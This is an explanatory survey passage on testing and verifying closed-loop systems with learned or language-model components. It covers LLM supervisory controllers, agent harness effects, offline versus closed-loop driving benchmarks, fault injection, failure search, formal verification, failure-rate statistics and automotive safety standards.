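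Itkin stresses that the experiment imposed this update rule on the agents, so it is not evidence that agents follow such a rule in ordinary use. It shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction accurately enough to reproduce its overshoot. The runs were also too short to show whether the swings would last.

A second study, closer to ordinary use, used 400 factual questions and a language model as the checker. Its results did not show whether a five-round delay made errors fluctuate more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

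The equation also fits factual questions less well. An estimate can be too high or too low, but a wrong answer to a factual question can't be overcorrected into an opposite error. Itkin shows that delayed correction eliminates an error that can't go below zero, as long as nothing keeps creating new error. If something does, the error can still oscillate. Until someone measures how real agents respond to late corrections, 0.285 is not a usable design limit for them.

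### A slow model above a fast controller

Language models are too slow and unpredictable to stabilise most machines directly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model instead sets parameters for a conventional controller. Every few seconds or minutes, the model sets values such as a target, a limit or a gain, and the faster controller uses them until the next update. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the old values.

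Their template for proving such a system stable has two premises:

- **A stable inner loop.** With the ideal parameters, the fast loop must be input-to-state stable, so that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation.
- **A bounded model error.** The error is the difference between the parameters the model chooses and the ideal ones. For any given size, there must be a known limit on the probability that the error exceeds it.

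If both hold, the deviation should stay within a range that depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and describe the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

The template also assumes that an error in the parameters changes the controller's action by at most a fixed multiple of that error. Whether this is true depends on what the language model sets. In the one-variable loop with b = 1, if the language model sets the target 0.1 too high, the plant settles 0.1 too high. If it sets the gain instead, an error of δ changes the action by δ times the deviation, so no fixed multiple of δ limits the change. A gain of 3 instead of 1.2 multiplies the deviation by −1.8 at every step. If the next call comes 20 steps later, the deviation will have grown more than 100,000-fold.

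The second premise is difficult to test. The ideal parameters are often unknown, so there may be nothing to compare the model's choices with. Even 300 calls without a large error show only that such errors probably occur in fewer than about 1 percent of calls in situations like those tested. A low error rate per call can also still mean frequent errors. If one call in 1,000 goes badly wrong and the system makes a call every ten seconds, it will have a serious error about every three hours.

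A designer can, however, have the harness reject any gain outside the range from 0.7 to 1.7. The one-variable loop then stays stable for any true b from 0.29 to 1.29, whatever the language model proposes. With several variables, the designer also has to check what happens when the gain changes, because switching among gains that are each stable can make a loop unstable. Even with these limits, a target within the permitted range can be wrong.

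### How much depends on the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that, among comparable leading models, the harness often affects an agent's success on long tasks more than the choice of model does. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the text the model received and retried failed commands. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions, and could return to one of the last ten states.

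| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model under the same harness. In public results on another programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code.

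The experiment's design favours the harness, because the researchers chose models with similar scores and compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one. They do not claim that the ratio is universal. Each combination had two runs of 100 tasks, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The full harness added several functions at once, so the scores do not show which helped most. Still, gains of this size are good evidence that retries, checks and recovery matter, and that a score for a model alone is a poor guide to an agent's reliability.

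A model may choose the wrong action even when the harness gives it a correct reading. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on 19,663 situations from agent tasks. For each situation, the system had to give the next action and, separately, answer factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

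That share is partly a result of how often these systems get the facts right. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94 percent of situations, so most of its errors were bound to occur in those situations. It chose the wrong action in about 10 percent of them and in 30 percent of the others, so errors were still about three times as common when it got a fact wrong. The questions may also have missed some facts that mattered.

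In artificial situations where the facts fully determined the right action, ordinary code that combined a model's own factual answers chose correctly 96 to 100 percent of the time. This suggests that a harness should make such decisions when the rule is known. In the realistic situations, supplying the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two systems. In the household simulation, telling one system the next sub-goal added 16 points, while supplying facts added at most 5.

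## How closed-loop systems are tested

The cheapest way to test a driving policy is to run it on recordings of human drivers and compare its actions with theirs. On the road, a policy that always steers slightly too far to the left would take the car out of its lane within seconds. But in a recording, each camera image comes from the middle of the lane, where the human kept the car, so the error never builds up.

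Researchers call this *open-loop* or *offline* evaluation because the policy's actions don't affect what it senses next. In *closed-loop* evaluation they do, which can lead to very different results. For example, the imitators in the one-variable loop looked almost alike on the expert's recordings but behaved very differently in closed loop.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two more reasons for the disagreement. Offline scores often penalise a good alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and recorded traffic doesn't react to the policy.

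### Offline scores and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 driving models and compared their steering errors on recorded data with their success rates in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most trials while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake hardly changes the average error because the average covers thousands of images.

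The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. These images resemble the view from a car that has turned off its path, so they test how the policy would correct itself.

Newer offline scores predict closed-loop driving better than older ones. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes one four-second plan from the policy and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, and progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight systems. They found no significant correlation across seven systems for the older measure, distance from the human driver's path. However, SafeDrive, a very cautious system, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where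 driving too slowly lowers the score.

Offline scores appear much less reliable when the comparison includes policies trained in a closed loop. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several policies in AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded streets so that the camera images match the car's position wherever the policy takes it. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, up to a maximum of 1.

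| Policy | NAVSIM score (offline) | AlpaSim score (closed loop) | Zero scores in 433 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |

The two policies with the lowest offline scores in the table did by far the best. They were also the only two trained in AlpaSim, and Gao and colleagues used the 433 scenes to choose between versions of their own policy, Lao Siji. Part of Lao Siji's lead is therefore specific to AlpaSim. On HUGSIM, a simulator that Gao and colleagues did not use for training, Lao Siji scored 0.460, WA-JEPA 0.461 and DrivoR 0.322.

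AlpaSim, as used here, closes only part of the loop, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the policy brakes unexpectedly, the car behind doesn't react. In Bench2Drive, the other road users react, but the scenes are artificial.

### When the test software does the driving

A closed-loop benchmark can also mislead, because the software around the policy is part of the loop. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces a policy's steering with steering toward the next point on the route. Without the replacement, the score of UniAD, a well-known system, fell from 53.4 to 19.8 on a ten-route subset, and it completed no route successfully. Another system, VAD, scored about 52 either way. A dummy policy that ignored all sensors and drove toward the route points at constant speed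 scored 48.6.

The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed, because it was calculated separately for each second and every second a car stood still counted as comfortable. Across eight systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still.

When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran all 220 routes, TFv6, the best system that drives from sensor data, completed 86 percent without an infraction. UniAD completed 11 percent after the corrections. A difference this large is informative despite the benchmark's faults, but for smaller ones, researchers need to check how much comes from the test software.

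### Injecting faults

An ordinary test run contains few sensor failures, so testers add them. They choose a fault, a time and a severity, run the loop, and compare the outcome with a run without the fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides software that adds faults at up to four levels of severity. The software schedules faults in bursts, and some faults, such as a cracked lens, keep the same pattern throughout a burst. Bursts matter because a few long gaps in the readings can destabilise a loop that tolerates many short ones.

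A closed-loop test also has to measure how the whole system behaves. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected errors into a simulated car's object detectors. For the camera-based detector, they set the error probability at 40 percent in snow, 55 percent in rain and 60 percent in fog, based on earlier findings about bad weather. They measured how often the car misjudged where objects were, but not how it drove, so their results show how errors spread through perception but not whether the loop would have corrected them.

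Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, measured the effect on driving. Their driving software ran on an embedded computer, connected to a second computer that simulated the car and the traffic. Engineers call this arrangement *hardware-in-the-loop*. It includes delays and timing variations that a pure simulation can miss. The table gives success rates when the system lost some of its camera images:

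| Task | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The same fault was nearly harmless when the system was following a car but made overtaking fail almost half the time, so the amount of image loss that is tolerable depends on the task. Hardware-in-the-loop trials still simulate images, tyres and traffic, so they provide no evidence about how the real ones behave.

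Testers can inject errors into the model in the same way. They can change the plant's mass or friction without changing the policy, or give the policy wrong values for an unchanged plant, as in the quadrotor study. Both methods test only the faults that the testers thought to inject.

### Raising gain and delay until the loop fails

A tester can measure a stability margin without a model. The tester multiplies the policy's corrections by a larger and larger factor, or delays them for longer and longer, until deviations no longer die out.

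Suppose the true b in the one-variable loop is 0.9 and the tester doesn't know it. At the normal gain of 1.2, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.12. At 1.5 times that gain, the multiplier is −0.42. A straight line through these two points reaches −1, the limit of stability, at 2.04 times the normal gain. This gives the tester the upper gain margin without making the loop unstable, which is important on a real machine. The tester can also calculate b from this margin, because the loop reaches its stability limit when bk is 2.2.

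Adding delay is just as simple. At the normal gain, one extra step destabilises the loop. At a gain of 0.6, the loop tolerates two extra steps but not three.

A neural network has no single gain setting, but a tester can raise the effective gain by scaling the network's output around the normal action, or add delay by holding its commands in a buffer. The measured margin applies only to the tested conditions and to small deviations. For instance, tests near the resting position of the wearable joint would not reveal that it diverges after a large deviation. A loop can also become unstable when two changes, each within its own margin, occur together. The loop with a gain of 0.6 tolerates either a doubled gain or two steps of delay, but not both.

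### Paired runs and the building stress test

Random variation between runs can hide the difference between two policies. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. To measure the difference between two policies with a standard error of half a point, a tester needs about 800 runs of each. The tester can reduce this number by giving both policies the same random disturbances, so that a hard run is hard for both. If their scores then have a correlation of 0.99, 8 paired runs give the same precision.

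Testing two versions of a system under identical conditions works best in a simulator, because nobody can repeat the same gust of wind on a real road. This helps less when a small difference in actions soon leads to a completely different situation, as it can in dense traffic. Gao and colleagues pair their results by scene, but because they trained each version only once, they still treat a difference in score as real only if it is above 0.034.

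The August 2026 building study, *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, adds a reference controller to the paired design. Every 15 minutes, a controller decides whether to boost the ventilation in each of 20 zones. It does so if the last carbon dioxide reading was at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). The reference controller applies the same rule to the true concentration, with the same delay of one step. Both controllers face the same occupancy and weather, so any difference between them comes from sensor errors. These are averages over 100 simulated runs of 30 days:

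| Controller | Decisions that differ from the reference | Time above 1,000 ppm | Comfort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, true concentration | 0% | 41.27% | 84.34 |
| Raw sensor readings | 2.59% | 41.26% | 84.34 |
| Median of the last three readings | 6.31% | 41.19% | 84.23 |
| No boost | 41.28% | 48.23% | 73.29 |

When sensor drift was eight times the nominal level, using the raw readings changed 7.00 percent of decisions. Yet the time above 1,000 ppm changed by only 0.2 percentage points, energy use by 0.3 percent, and comfort by less than 0.1 points. These effects were small because unnecessary and missed boosts partly cancelled each other, and the air in a room changes too slowly for one wrong decision to matter much. Taking the median of three readings, a common way to reduce noise, more than doubled the number of changed decisions because it made the controller react later.

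The building is synthetic, and its numbers do not come from a real one. The drift was as likely to go up as down, so the study did not test a constant bias. A sensor that always reads 200 ppm too low, for example, would delay every boost until the true concentration reached 1,200 ppm. Averages over 20 zones and 100 runs can also hide one badly ventilated room. Above all, a room's carbon dioxide settles at some level without control, whereas a plant that is unstable without control, such as a drone, may not remain stable with the same share of wrong decisions.

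### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely produce the worst case, so testers search for it directly. They define a family of scenarios by a few numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead and the moment it brakes. A score, such as the smallest gap between the cars, measures how close each run came to failure. An optimiser reruns the simulation many times, changing the numbers to lower the score. Yuan and Kurdahi mention two established tools for this: Scenic, a language for describing scenarios, and VerifAI, which searches through them.

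In the one-variable loop with a true b of 1.5, each step multiplies a deviation by −0.6. If disturbances are random values between −0.1 and 0.1, a typical deviation is 0.07. A search would find that disturbances alternating between the two extremes drive the deviation to 0.25.

Testers can also search for faults. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) searches for the memory bits that, when flipped, most distort a driving network's planned path, and for the most dangerous moment to flip them. It then tests these faults in 400 closed-loop simulations, running each combination of four traffic scenarios and five fault types 20 times.

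Engineers can replay a failure found this way and fix its cause. But the search doesn't show how often the failure would occur, since it is designed to pick unlikely cases. It may also find crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when another car pulls in half a metre ahead. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the optimiser may have missed the dangerous region.

### Field trials and monitoring

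Field trials usually begin in *shadow mode*, in which a human drives the vehicle while the policy runs and its actions go only to a log. This exposes the policy to real sensors and traffic, but the test is still open-loop. The next stages put the policy in control on a closed track and then on public roads with a safety driver. Developers gradually expand the permitted speeds, areas and weather as results come in.

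Trials with a safety driver are the only tests that use the real plant. When the driver takes over, however, the run ends, and developers can't see whether the policy could have recovered. They can simulate what would have happened, but the result then depends on a model again.

Testing continues after release through monitoring. The system compares each reading with the model's prediction, and records how often its safety filter intervenes and how hard its actuators work. Actuator effort matters because feedback can hide a fault. For example, a car on cruise control still holds its speed when pulling a trailer, so only the wider throttle opening shows that the car is responding differently.

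A useful monitor has to raise an alarm while recovery is still possible, without raising too many false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will raise one about every 17 minutes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor by injecting faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, close to the points where they do the most harm. The paper evaluates whether the monitor rejects these commands in time and how often it rejects valid ones.

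### Errors in the simulator

Most of these methods rely on a simulator, which is a model with errors of its own. Researchers can check it by running the same policies in the simulator and on the real machine. *DREAM* (2026) did this with three robot policies on two tasks, packing fruit and putting a block in a bowl. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case, so it was better for comparing policies than for predicting how often they would succeed. Three policies is a small sample, since a random ranking would be right one time in six on a single task.

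Researchers can also compare simulators with each other. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) runs the same driving policy in two simulators, one that generates camera images with a neural network and one that reconstructs them from recordings. If the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong, but matching results don't rule out a shared error, such as the same inaccurate tyre model.

A policy trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so a test in the same simulator can overstate how well the policy works. A test in a second, separately built simulator gives better evidence.

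### Formal verification

Tests cover individual runs, while *formal verification* tries to prove a property for every run that a model allows. One approach computes *reachable sets*. Starting from all possible initial states, it computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, then repeats this for each step. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, the modeled system never enters that region.

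Suppose the one-variable loop has a gain of 1.2, the initial deviation can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and b can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The multiplier is then between −0.6 and 0.6, so the deviation is between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step and between −0.36 and 0.36 after two.

With a neural network as the policy, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the software calculates a larger set that contains it, which can easily become too large. For example, if b is exactly 1, the next deviation is always zero. But if the software uses only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and u (−1.2 to 1.2), it has to allow for every combination and gives a bound of 2.4 on the size of the next deviation. Splitting the range of x into ten parts reduces this bound to 0.24, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids behind safety filters. Modern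 tools reduce the work by tracking how u depends on x.

The other main approach uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step from every state in a region except the target, and no step leaves the region, the plant returns to the target from anywhere in the region. In the example with b from 0.5 to 1.5, V = x² works because each step reduces V to at most 36 percent of its previous value. For harder plants, a program can train a second neural network to represent V. A verifier then searches for states where V fails to decrease, and the program adds them to the training data and retrains the network, repeating until the verifier finds none.

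These methods work for small systems. In recent editions of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, the largest plants with neural policies were a quadrotor and an aeroplane with 12 state variables each, and the networks had at most a few hundred neurons. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) verified policies for plants such as a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. A policy that drives a car from camera images is much harder to verify, partly because nobody has equations for every image the camera could capture.

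A proof also applies only to the model it assumes. If the true b is 1.9, the proof for b between 0.5 and 1.5 is still correct, but the real loop diverges. Verification therefore has to include a range of model errors, and field data have to justify that range. If the data do justify it, a proof can rule out rare failures that tests would probably miss.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

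Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

Driving enough miles to test self-driving cars for rare accidents is impractical. Pan and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock's 2016 estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so by the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers.

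Testing mainly under dangerous conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose failures happen only during a long sensor gap, and such a gap occurs in 1 run in 1,000. Thirty runs with a gap and no failures put an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate during gaps, or about 1 in 10,000 overall. This takes 99.9 percent fewer runs, but the result depends on both assumptions.

The bound also requires that the test runs resemble actual use. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times gives little evidence about other scenarios, and 30,000 simulated runs without ice give no evidence about icy roads. After a software update, the earlier runs are weaker evidence because the new version may fail in new ways.

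### What safety standards require

Aviation rules show why testing alone can't be enough. For large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Engineers combine tests with an argument about the design. If a system fails only when two independent channels both fail, each channel can be allowed to fail about once in 32,000 hours, and showing that it meets this limit takes roughly 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But those tests don't show that the channels are independent, and a shared fault like the frozen sensors on the Airbus near Perpignan would invalidate the calculation.

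For road vehicles, several standards divide up the problem:

- **ISO 26262** covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It grades hazards by how severe, how frequent and how controllable they are, and recommends fault injection for the higher grades. For the highest, the target for random hardware failures is below 1 in 100 million hours.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that mistakes a white trailer for the sky. Developers have to look for situations that trigger such errors and justify that the remaining risk, including from situations they haven't found, is acceptable.
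- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components, including their training data.
- **UL 4600** requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It does not prescribe particular tests.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible and to report on safety after the vehicles enter service.
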